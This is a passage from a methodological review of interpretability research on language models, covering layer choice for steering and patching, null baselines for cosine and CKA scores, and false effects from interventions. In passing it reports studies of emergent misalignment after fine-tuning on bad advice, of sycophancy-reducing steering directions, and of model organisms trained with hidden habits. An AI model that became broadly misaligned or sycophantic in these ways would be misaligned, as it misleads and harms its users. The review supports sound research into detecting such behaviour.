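This version of the tuned lens multiplies each number in the activation by its own factor ($\odot$ means entry by entry) and adds a constant. The analysis started from a slightly different count of 14 unreadable cases, and 13 of them stayed unreadable. The exception, naming a word's first letter in Llama Instruct, rose from 0.047 to 0.128, just above the threshold. However, this lens can't combine different numbers in the activation, so it can't undo a rotation. The answers could still be present along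 directions that the final step doesn't read.

Nadaf therefore also trained a small nonlinear network to predict the answer from activations, and tested it on words not seen in training. A second network, trained on shuffled answers, showed how well a network could score without any real link between word and answer. A case passed if the first network beat the second by at least five percentage points, and five of the 10 did. The clearest pass was naming first letters in Gemma-2-9B Instruct, where the logit lens had an accuracy of 0.081 and the network reached 0.912 at layer 38 of 42.

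Nadaf describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder, but three of them involve naming an object's colour. There are so few common colours that the network trained on shuffled answers already had the right one in its top ten at least 88 per cent of the time. That left almost no room for the real network to do better, so the test is uninformative for colours. The remaining two are first letters in base Llama and synonyms in Mistral Instruct.

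Another problem is that the study took the two measures from different runs. All these decoders read activations from runs without steering, in which the model may not have been doing the task at all. When Nadaf applied the logit lens to steered runs of Mistral Instruct, the readability of colours rose from 0.012 to 0.918. One of the five "invisible" cases therefore becomes readable when both measures are taken from the same run.

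In base Llama, capitals stayed unreadable even in steered runs, with a maximum of 0.078 at any layer. This is odd because the lens at the last layer gives the model's own next-token prediction. A likely explanation is that the model often gave the capital a few tokens later. The lens test counted only the answer's first token in the next position, whereas steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens. For first letters the limit was three tokens, and a single letter can easily appear in that span by chance. The 10 cases are therefore good evidence that depth isn't the only reason for disagreement, but weaker evidence that steering works through information no decoder can find.

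Activation patching worked best at yet another depth. When Nadaf patched between runs steered with vectors from different prompt templates, recovery in Llama Instruct peaked at layers 24 to 32, much later than the best steering layers for capitals and past tenses. Late patches may succeed simply because they copy a nearly complete answer.

### Token position and task

Even at a single layer, the choice of token can reverse a causal result. A language model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill. It then decodes, generating one token at a time and reusing stored results from earlier tokens. In *DECODESHARE*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a subspace that many tasks share. They estimated it once from activations during decoding and once from the last token of the prompt, with 48 directions each time.

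At layer 10, the subspace estimated from the prompt was nearly perpendicular to the one estimated from decoding. Removing the decoding subspace while the model was decoding lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 percentage points on seven benchmarks. Removing the prompt subspace changed accuracy by 0.2 points, about the same as removing a random subspace (0.3). A researcher who took the geometry from the prompt and intervened during decoding would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't depend on shared structure.

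Part of this contrast may come from the size of the intervention. A subspace estimated from decoding activations usually captures more of those activations, so removing it changes them more. Shao and colleagues checked for this in Llama-2-7B-Chat with two controls that removed directions outside the shared subspace and matched the average size of the change. Removing the shared subspace lowered accuracy on the question set CommonsenseQA from 51.7 to 21.7 per cent. Accuracy under the controls was 47.8 and 54.0 per cent, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the damage.

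The effect of the shared subspace also changed with depth in a way that wasn't visible in its geometry. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Shao and colleagues found 92 shared directions at layer 4, 73 at layer 10 and 111 at layer 24. They took multiple-choice maths questions that the model got wrong only after they removed the shared subspace. They then filled in the missing part of the activation with the same part from a different question. This corrected 96.6 per cent of the errors at layer 4 and 96.1 per cent at layer 10, but only 24.6 per cent at layer 24. Using the part from the same question corrected every error at all three layers.

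By layer 24, the shared directions may have carried the donor's own answer. Since the questions have five options, that answer would be right by chance about a fifth of the time. But in Falcon-7B-Instruct, the transferred part still corrected 92.0 per cent of errors at layer 24.

The best layer can also differ between behaviours in the same model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied model organisms, which are models trained to have a known habit so that researchers can test whether interpretability methods reveal it. One habit was to favour Italian food, and another was to mention submarines in any military discussion. In models based on the 16-layer OLMo2-1B, steering revealed the food habit much better at layer 7 than at layers 14 and 15, but the later layers worked better for the submarine habit.

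The ranking of models can change even between adjacent layers. Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to the difference in activations between each trained model and its original, and added up the probabilities of tokens related to the habit. Among five models with the submarine habit, one had the lowest total at layer 14 (0.003) and the highest at layer 15 (0.687). Researchers who tested only one of these layers could have concluded that this model was the hardest of the five to interpret or the easiest, depending on which layer they chose.

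### Comparing the measures at the same depth

The basic control is to take both measures at the same layer, token position and stage of generation. If a researcher steers French opposites at the last prompt token of layer 12, the cosine between $v_E$ and $v_F$ should come from there too. This works when both measures concern the same information. It would be poor for comparing a function vector with the logit lens, because a vector that sets a task at layer 5 need not make the answer readable there.

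A full layer sweep reveals such gaps by repeating both measures at every layer and plotting a curve for each. If the similarity curve peaks several layers after the steering curve, the disagreement may come from measuring at different layers. If similarity is high at every layer and no intervention has an effect at any of them, the choice of layer does not explain the disagreement. Walsh and Barkett steered at only one layer, and steering earlier might have changed the model's bets.

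Sweeps need a common scale because activations differ in size from layer to layer, so the same steering vector can be a large change at one layer and a small one at another. *How Far Can You Steer?* avoided this problem by scaling its vectors to the activations at each layer. An earlier paper by Reblitz-Richardson reported that a measure of how fragile a layer's information is differed by a factor of 7 to 15 between early and late layers. Correcting for activation size reduced the factor to about 2.

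Pooling all layers into one correlation can mislead, as pooling easy and hard tasks can, because similarity and causal effect may both rise with depth.

A researcher can locate the commitment depth by patching in an activation known to change the answer at each layer in turn. The model commits somewhere between the last layer where the patch works and the first where it fails. A failed patch doesn't by itself show that the model has committed, since the output score may have had no room to move. Reblitz-Richardson recommends reporting the intervention's depth relative to commitment with every claim about what a model reads, and comparing models only at layers that come before commitment in both.

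### The cost of choosing the best layer

A sweep creates a statistical problem if the researcher then reports only the best layer. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which has a real effect, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$$

Searching over token positions or steering strengths as well raises it further. Searching also favours whichever measure has more settings to try. Nadaf reported the best steering result over all layers and at least eight strengths, but for the logit lens there were only layers to search. A marginal case is therefore more likely to count as steerable than as readable.

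The cleanest solution is to choose the layer on one set of examples and report its score on another. This also removes a bias that exists even when the effect is real. The best of 32 noisy scores tends to be too high, because a layer is more likely to score highest when noise raises its score. Szablewski and colleagues report the best of two or three layers for each method. They note that the confidence intervals for one method, in which a second model describes the activations in words, don't account for choosing the best layer.

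When there are too few examples to split, the researcher can correct the significance test instead. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.16 per cent for 32 layers. This is usually too strict because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so their scores are correlated and 32 layers give far fewer than 32 independent chances of a false positive. If all the layers gave identical results, the chance of a false positive would be 5 per cent even without the correction.

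A permutation test on the maximum accounts for these correlations without estimating them. Suppose the researcher has cosine and transfer scores at each layer for 50 pairs of tasks, with no task in more than one pair.

1. Calculate the correlation between cosine and transfer at every layer, and record the largest absolute value, $M$.
2. Shuffle the transfer scores among the pairs, using the same shuffle at every layer.
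3. Recalculate all 32 correlations and record the largest absolute value, $M_b$.
4. Repeat the last two steps $B$ times, for example 10,000.

The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \ge M\}}{B + 1}$$

where # means the number of shuffles that meet the condition. Using the same shuffle at every layer breaks the link between cosine and transfer but keeps the correlations between layers. Each shuffled maximum therefore has the same advantage from searching as the real one.

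With 50 pairs, a correlation of about 0.28 is significant at the 5 per cent level if the researcher tests a single layer chosen in advance. If the researcher picks the best of 32 independent layers, the threshold rises to about 0.43. For correlated layers, the threshold lies in between, and researchers can find it from the shuffles. They can't tell from the number of layers alone whether a best-layer correlation of 0.35 is significant.

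If the same task appears in several pairs, the pairs are not independent, so the researcher should shuffle task labels rather than pairs, as *How Far Can You Steer?* did with its seven behaviours. If scores are much noisier at some layers than at others, the noisy layers will dominate the maximum. Dividing each layer's score by its standard deviation across shuffles prevents this.

### What layer matching can't settle

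A layer in one model has no exact counterpart in another. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so layer 12 is 38 per cent of the way up Llama and 29 per cent of the way up Gemma. Matching by relative depth would pair Llama's layer 12 with Gemma's layer 16, but this assumes that both models reach each stage of a task at the same relative depth. Llama and OLMo committed at different layers in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, so even the same layer number can correspond to different stages of a decision.

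Matching layers by commitment depth is more meaningful, but that depth depends on the task and on the patch used to locate it. Matching can also be circular. If a researcher pairs layers because their CKA is high, the high CKA of those pairs is no longer a finding. Similarly, choosing the layers where a patch works best guarantees some causal effect, so the final comparison should use new examples.

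Finally, a mechanism may be spread across several layers. Suppose that five successive layers each add a fifth of the signal that the output depends on. A sweep that removes one layer's contribution at a time would weaken the signal by only 20 per cent each time, so it would find five small effects. Nadaf suggests something similar for Gemma-2-9B Instruct, where steering worked better than in Llama Instruct but patching one layer at a time recovered an average of only 0.10, compared with 0.30 in Llama. Intervening on several layers together can test this explanation, although it also changes the model's activations more.

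## What would each measure show if there were nothing to find?

Geometric and causal measures often score well above zero even when there is nothing to find. A cosine of 0.3 between two directions would almost never occur by chance if a model's activations spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, but it could easily occur if they effectively filled only 15. Adding a random direction to the activations also changes the output. So when geometry and an intervention disagree, one of the two scores may be no higher than chance. Researchers find the score expected by chance, called the null baseline, by using a null, a procedure that removes the structure in question but keeps as much else as possible.

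### Chance scores in an evenly filled space

The simplest null uses random directions. Let $u$ and $v$ be two of them, each of length 1, in $d$ dimensions. No axis is special, so we can rotate the space until $u$ lies along the first axis, and the cosine is then just $v_1$, the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $v$ add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. Positive and negative values are equally likely. Hence

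$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(u,v)] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{SD}[\cos(u,v)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

At $d = 4{,}096$, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* uses this random baseline for models with 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions and treats any cosine beyond ±0.05 as more than three standard deviations from zero. That is correct at 4,096 dimensions, but at 2,560 a cosine of 0.05 is only about 2.5 standard deviations from zero.

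The same argument gives the chance overlap of two random $k$-dimensional subspaces. The matrix $U_E^{\top}U_F$ has $k^2$ entries, each of them a cosine with an average square of $1/d$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{overlap}] = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{k^2}{d} = \frac{k}{d}$$

For CKA, chance also depends on the number of items, $n$. Every word is very similar to itself, so the diagonal entries of the two word-by-word tables match even when the tables have nothing else in common. For unrelated activations that spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, the expected score is roughly

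$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d}{d+n}$$

With 50 words and 4,096 dimensions, the baseline is 0.99. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 37,000 words. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* derives the same dependence on $d/n$ and shows that models can look more alike simply because they are wider. Scores based on nearest neighbours have a much lower baseline. If each item has $k$ neighbours, two unrelated models share $k/(n-1)$ of them on average, whatever their width.

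### How many dimensions the activations fill

These formulas treat all directions as equally likely, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. The participation ratio measures how many dimensions they effectively fill. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th principal component,

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If all $d$ directions have equal variance, $D = d$, and if one direction has all the variance, $D = 1$. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give $D = 100/66$, or about 1.5.

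To calculate chance scores, we replace $d$ with $D$. If we draw two vectors at random from the same distribution as the activations, their squared dot product averages $\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ and their squared lengths each average $\sum_i\lambda_i$. Their squared cosine is therefore typically about $1/D$, and the cosine's standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt D$.

Reblitz-Richardson measured $D$ at the last prompt token, where chat models determine whether to refuse. $D$ was 14.7 in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, although these models' activations contain thousands of numbers. $D$ was between 27 and 97 on the text of the requests themselves.

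| Chance level | 4,096 dimensions | 15 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a cosine | 0.016 | 0.26 |
| A cosine of 0.3, in standard deviations | 19 | 1.2 |
| Overlap of two four-dimensional subspaces | 0.001 | 0.27 |
| CKA for 50 words | 0.99 | 0.23 |

A narrow space thus makes a high cosine more likely by chance and a high CKA less likely. In the earlier OLMo-3 result, for example, the inert moral component had a cosine of 0.35 with the harm direction, which is only 1.3 standard deviations from zero at a site where $D$ is 14.7.

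Researchers have to estimate $D$ at the layer and token where they take the cosine. With $n$ prompts, the estimate can't exceed $n-1$, so a small sample makes the space look lower-dimensional than it is.

### Stricter nulls

Stricter nulls keep more of the original data and analysis, which rules out more of the uninteresting reasons a score might exceed them. The order in the table is approximate because each null keeps something that another removes.

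| Null | What it keeps | What a score above it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | The number of dimensions | Coincidence in an evenly filled space |
| Shuffled labels or pairs | The activations | A score that doesn't depend on which label or item goes with which activation |
| Covariance-matched directions | The uneven spread of the activations | Similarity that comes from a few high-variance directions |
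| Untrained network | The architecture and the inputs | Structure that exists before any learning |
| Unrelated concepts | The trained model and the whole analysis | Structure that the analysis finds for any concepts |

Almost anything a researcher extracts from a trained model will score higher than random directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies why fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one topic can make it misbehave on others. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional persona subspace for each of four domains, including code and sport. The subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, 657 times the chance level of 4/5,120.

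But the same procedure with contrasts in writing style gave an overlap of 0.801, about 1,025 times chance. An overlap of 657 times chance is therefore weak evidence of anything specific to personas. Nadaf points out that style should overlap across domains, because formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in medicine and in code, and that a better test is whether the persona subspace lies inside the style subspace. The overlap between the two combined subspaces was 0.182, below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf had set in advance. Most of the persona structure is therefore distinct from style, but 0.182 is still more than 100 times chance for subspaces of that size.

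Shuffling keeps the activations and breaks only the links between them. For CKA, the researcher pairs each English word with the wrong French word, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses the shuffled scores to set a threshold $\tau$, for example the value that only 5 per cent of them exceed, and rescales the observed score $s$ so that everything below the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

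$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

Calibration changes a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 to 0.2. Earlier studies found that vision and language models become more alike as they grow. After calibration, which also allowed for best-layer selection, this trend largely disappeared from CKA and other global scores, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

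For a direction such as $v_E$, the equivalent shuffle flips the sign of each paired difference at random before averaging. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found in *SteerCheck* that much of the original direction remains after this shuffle. They took a direction that makes Qwen3-14B less sycophantic and rebuilt it 320 times with random signs. About a quarter of the rebuilt directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. The standard deviation of these cosines was 0.577, compared with 0.014 for random directions.

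This happens because random signs mainly shorten the average, and researchers then scale it back to full length. If the individual differences $d_i$ lie mostly along one line, so does their average, whatever the signs. Luo and colleagues estimate the spread of the cosines as

$$\mathrm{SD}[\cos] \approx A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i\,(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

where $u$ is the original direction with length 1 and rms is the root mean square over pairs. Adding more pairs does not reduce $A$. In 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the simulated standard deviation ranged from 0.440 to 0.921. Many of the "null" directions are therefore close copies of the direction under test, or of its opposite. A real direction can fail to beat them for that reason alone, and Luo and colleagues recommend publishing $A$ with any such comparison.

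Covariance-matched directions are random draws from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations. In practice, this null replaces $d$ with the measured $D$. For one set of OLMo-3 activations, $D$ was 43, so $1/\sqrt D$ is 0.15 and about 5 per cent of cosines should lie beyond ±0.30. Simulating the null gave a similar cutoff of 0.26.

### Untrained networks and unrelated concepts

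Even a network that has learned nothing can appear to contain meaningful structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis at the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper collects similar results from AI, where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In the paper's own demonstration, a simple probe used the activations of a randomly initialised model to predict, with some success, whether a film review was positive. This probably worked because random layers still pass on information about which words a review contains.

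Correcting for multiple tests would have saved the salmon study, but it doesn't help when the effect in a random network is large. The remedy is to run the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the network and see whether the trained one scores higher. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, did this for 44 vision and language models. After rotating one model's activations to line up with another's, they computed two scores for inputs $i$ and $j$, with activations $a$ in one model and $b$ in the other:

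$$\text{cross-object} = \cos(a_i - b_i,\ a_j - b_j), \qquad \text{cross-model} = \cos(a_i - a_j,\ b_i - b_j)$$

Cross-object similarity was between 0.87 and 0.96 in trained networks and just as high in untrained ones. If one model's activations centre on (10, 0) and the other's on (0, 0), the offset $a_i - b_i$ is close to (10, 0) for every input, so the cosine between offsets is close to 1 whatever the models have learned. Shang and colleagues included the score as a control for this reason. Cross-model similarity was near zero in untrained networks. In trained ones, it averaged 0.91 between language models for differences between concepts, such as dog and cat, and 0.49 between vision and language models. The cross-model score of 0.49 is therefore better evidence of learned structure than the cross-object score of 0.96.

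An untrained network may lack the dominant directions that training can produce. Its chance cosine similarities would then be lower than the trained network's, making it too low a baseline. Resetting a single block or using a partly trained version of the model gives a closer match.

An even stricter control changes only the concepts. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues re-examined the finding that in Gemma-2B, the vector for a broad concept such as "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vector for a narrower concept, such as "mammal", and the broad one. The categories also form the corners of a regular-looking shape, a polytope. They ran the same code on five nonsense categories, each defined by roughly 100 unrelated objects, and got the same geometry. Joy was also perpendicular to sadness, although opposites should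 point in opposite directions. Random, untrained unembedding vectors gave the same pattern.

The cause is whitening, the covariance adjustment behind the causal inner product, which makes almost all unembedding vectors nearly perpendicular. Suppose that three tokens have the perpendicular unit vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$, and that we declare them a category with the average vector $m = (a+b+c)/3$. Then

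$$m \cdot (a - m) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

so the category is perpendicular to the difference between its member and itself, even if the three tokens have nothing in common. Gemma-2B has more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors can't all be exactly perpendicular, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that in a space of 2,048 dimensions they would come close by default.

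A researcher studying opposites could apply this null by comparing $v_E$ with French directions for other tasks. If $v_E$ has a cosine of 0.60 with the French opposites direction and 0.55 with the French past-tense direction, most of the similarity is not specific to opposites.

The choice of null can change a study's overall conclusion. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) used an automated system to test 141 hypotheses about models of gene activity. About 27 of the 111 hypotheses on a single topic had positive results against the first null chosen for them. Fewer than 15 remained positive when the score had to exceed the 95th percentile of every null at once. In lung tissue, for example, the arrangement of genes contained more loops than shuffled data in 11 of 12 layers. But none of 24 tests was significant against a null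 that rewired each gene's neighbours but kept their number.

### When the null or the measurement fails

A strict null can be impossible to beat. In the covariance-matched null, a few dominant dimensions may hold so much of the variance that nearly all the random vectors point the same way. Reblitz-Richardson found that the 95th percentile of the cosine between such vectors was 0.90 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.995 in Qwen2.5-7B. Even two nearly identical directions would look unremarkable compared with these vectors, so failing to beat the null doesn't show whether the directions are related.

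A baseline close to the maximum score is the warning sign. The usual correction is to divide each number in the activation by its standard deviation, then recalculate both the directions and the null. This raised $D$ from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. Another correction removes every dimension that holds more than 5 per cent of the variance. The two corrections can give conflicting results. In a test of whether refusal lies within the subspace for moral content, refusal scored higher than the controls after rescaling (0.20 against 0.10) but lower after removal (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no adjustment can fix such a case and that the researcher should measure at a different position or with a different prompt format.

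Even with a sound null, a measurement can fail its positive control. Reblitz-Richardson tested which directions lay in OLMo-3's moral subspace at the last prompt token, using moral directions as the positive control. Each moral direction was projected onto a subspace built without it, and a score of 1 would mean that the direction lay entirely inside. The moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random covariance-matched directions.

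With 14.7 effective dimensions, a random direction should have a projection of about $\sqrt{3/14.7} = 0.45$ onto a three-dimensional subspace. The positive control was therefore at chance, and the test couldn't distinguish moral directions from random ones. A low score for refusal would not have shown that refusal was separate from morality. Rescaling did not help because the problem was that the space had few effective dimensions, not that one dimension dominated.

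In OLMo-3, the directions for refusal and moral judgement have a cosine of no more than 0.10 at this token. That is compatible with the model actively keeping them apart, but also with no relationship at all. If chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.26, about three in ten random pairs would be at least that close to perpendicular. Reblitz-Richardson argues that one can still compare the two directions directly at this token, but goes too far in reading the low cosine as a sign of active separation.

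A positive control also shows how high a score can realistically go. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, compared the weight changes from training a model on easy tasks with those from training on harder ones, and found a cosine of only 0.06 to 0.10. McClendon set a floor using random weight changes of the same form, including some with the same distribution of strengths as the real ones, and a ceiling by comparing two checkpoints from a single training run. The observed cosine was above the floor and well below the ceiling, which suggests a small but real shared component.

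Splitting the data gives a similar ceiling for directions in activations. Suppose the direction for English opposites is estimated twice, each time from half of the words, and the two estimates have a cosine of 0.6 because they are noisy. A cosine of 0.55 between the English and French directions is then close to the highest score one could expect.

### The null for interventions

For steering, the basic null is a random direction of equal norm, added at the same site. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a direction for correct answers that passed this comparison. Researchers derived it from 200 questions and tested it on 617 others. Going from the strongest negative to the strongest positive steering changed the outcome by 9.1 percentage points for the learned direction and by −0.8 points for a random one. In Nadaf's experiment, removing the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning cut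 broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 to 0.0 per cent, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension changed nothing. However, removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the subspace isn't specific to the way misalignment spreads. Reblitz-Richardson, by contrast, found that a steering effect of the kind researchers often publish as causal evidence failed the comparison with random directions.

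Two vectors of equal norm can disturb a model by very different amounts, so Luo and colleagues scaled each direction to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. They then compared their anti-sycophancy direction with three sets of 320 directions. Its average effect on the logit difference between two answers was 4.23.

| Null directions | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | 95th percentile of the effect | Number that beat the real effect |
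|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random within the top eight principal components | 0.338 | 3.84 | 0 |
| Rebuilt with random signs | 0.577 | 4.12 | 4 |

The random directions had an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the real direction's effect, so comparing steering with no steering would have overstated how much of the effect was specific to the real direction. At the 1 per cent level that Luo and colleagues had set in advance, the real direction's effect was significantly larger than the first two nulls but not the sign-flipped one. The four directions with larger effects all had a cosine of at least 0.80 with the real direction, so the failure does not show that the effect was unrelated to sycophancy.

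The experiment also contains some of the best evidence that geometry can predict causal effects. Among the sign-flipped directions, cosine with the real direction had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the steering effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* found only 0.29, but it compared different behaviours, whose directions the model may process in different ways. Luo and colleagues varied one direction and measured one outcome, with cosines from strongly negative to strongly positive. The effect was far from proportional to the cosine. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73 per cent of the full effect, so a large effect doesn't identify one direction as the right one. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

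The number of random directions limits how strong the evidence can be. With $B$ of them, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 are just enough for the 5 per cent level. Luo and colleagues began with 100 and found that, after correcting for three nulls, no result could have reached the 1 per cent level. They also needed a positive control to check that something could pass their tests. A direction that makes a model continue English text in French passed all of them in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, although this depended on assuming that both signs were almost exactly equally likely.

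### What a null can't establish

Beating a null rules out one explanation for a score, but the null is useful only if the score can respond to what the null removes. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this with linear maps that translate activations from one Pythia language model into another. A map passed if either its $R^2$ or the CKA between the two models exceeded 0.5 on new text. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the second model's activations that the map predicts.

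The study applied this criterion to five kinds of null mapping in four pairs of models and layers, and the criterion accepted 12 of the 20. One null was a genuine map with its output randomly rotated. After the rotation, the median $R^2$ was −0.96, much worse than always predicting the average, but CKA stayed at 0.61 because it compares the two sets of activations without using the map.

The figure of 12 out of 20 therefore mostly reflects a criterion that used CKA as evidence of something CKA doesn't measure, and is not a general error rate for geometric measures. $R^2$ would not have been enough either, since maps fitted on disjoint text had a median $R^2$ of 0.65.

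In the intervention test, the researchers changed an activation in one model, used the map to make the corresponding change in the other, and compared the effects on the two outputs. The median correlation between the effects was 0.80 for the genuine maps and close to zero for every kind of null, including the maps fitted on disjoint text. The test accepted all four genuine maps and none of the 20 nulls. In protein models, the descriptive criterion accepted 12 of 15 nulls, and adding the intervention test again excluded all of them.

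A measure can reject every null and still support too strong a conclusion. In the same study, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and labelled each feature with the next token most over-represented when the feature was active. They accepted a label if the token was more than four times as common as usual. This rule rejected all 16 null features, such as random directions and scrambled features. The researchers then removed accepted features from the model to test whether this harmed predictions of the labelled token more than other predictions. It did for 45 per cent of 405 features, compared with 0.5 per cent of control features that were active about as often and as strongly.

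The labels therefore carried information about what the features do, but more than half of them failed the causal test. The test itself may have caused some of those failures. As a positive control, the researchers removed directions that should affect the labelled token by construction. The test detected 90 per cent of these directions in the two smaller-model configurations. In the two larger-model configurations, removal often had the wrong relative effect, so a failure there is hard to interpret. When the researchers activated features where they were normally inactive, instead of removing them, 65 per cent of the labels passed.

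## When does an intervention give the wrong answer?

When a geometric and a causal measure disagree, the causal one may be wrong, even though it comes from changing the model and observing what happens. An intervention can produce a false effect, which is a change in the output that doesn't reflect how the model works on ordinary inputs. It can also produce a false absence, where the output changes very little or not at all even though the model does use the part under test. Either error can make a causal result contradict a geometric score that supports the right conclusion.

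| Problem | How it creates a false effect | How it creates a false absence |
|---|---|---|
| Activations outside the normal range | Units that are normally silent switch on | Side effects appear only in contexts that nobody tested |
| Dormant pathway | The patch moves a direction that ordinary inputs leave still | |
| Backup components | | Other components take over |
| Edit in the wrong place | The edit removes parts of other components | The intended component stays mostly intact |
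| Unsuitable output score | All logits shift together | The score can't register the change |
| Patching one site at a time | | Interactions between sites stay hidden |
| No matched control for a transfer | General context moves the output, not the operation under test | |

### Activations outside the normal range

A patched activation combines parts of two runs, and the model may never produce that combination on its own. Suppose ordinary activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Copying the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is about $1.41r$ from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that enough patches will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

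They also found that three common methods produced activations outside the normal range. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two groups' average activations. Sparse autoencoders replace an activation with an approximate reconstruction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace where swapping values between two runs produces the output that a hypothesis predicts. For each method, the researchers measured the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. The altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

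Some of this divergence is harmless. If the next weight matrix $W$ maps a change $v$ to zero, then $W(h+v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$, and the rest of the computation is unaffected. Divergence is also harmless if later layers use only the sign of a number and the patch gives it an unusual size without changing its sign. Grant and colleagues stress that whether divergence is harmless depends on the claim being tested. A change that $W$ maps to zero can still alter the individual products summed in the multiplication, which matters if the claim is about single weights.

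They call divergence "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway. Their example has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network's score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A.

| Activation | Outputs of the hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
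| First B input plus the mean difference | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input plus the mean difference | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the mean difference between A and B moves both B inputs into class A, so the intervention looks completely successful, even though only the second input gets there through the first unit, as an ordinary A input does. The first B input's whole score comes from the third unit, which no ordinary input activates.

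As a check, Grant and colleagues move the altered activation to the nearest mixture of ordinary A activations, and the network then no longer assigns it to class A. This check is less conclusive than it looks because it also rejects the result that used a normal unit. For both B inputs, the nearest mixture is the midpoint of the two A activations, which also has a score of 0.

A hidden pathway can also make an intervention look safe when it isn't. In an extended version of the network, the network still classifies the first altered B input as A when an additional context signal is weak. When the signal is 0.8, it assigns the same altered activation to a third class, C, although no ordinary activation leads to C at that signal level. Testing every possible context is infeasible, so an experiment can't rule out such side effects.

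To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a loss to the training of DAS. Let $\hat h$ be the altered activation and $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$ the average of natural activations from inputs that already have the values the patch is meant to produce. The counterfactual latent loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\mathrm{CL}})$$

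The total loss is $\varepsilon\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}$ plus the usual DAS loss, which rewards producing the predicted output. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of $\varepsilon$ brought altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering intervention accuracy. On synthetic data, a version of the loss that applies only to the subspaces under test lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99 per cent in both cases. It also worked better on groups of classes left out of training.

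A hidden pathway can still be active when the distance is smaller, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence. Ablation that sets a head's output to exactly zero has the same problem. Huang notes that the model never saw such activations in training, so some of the measured effect may come from the unfamiliar activations rather than the loss of the head.

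### Dormant pathways

One kind of false effect caused a dispute about subspace patching in 2023. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can work by combining two directions that have no effect separately.

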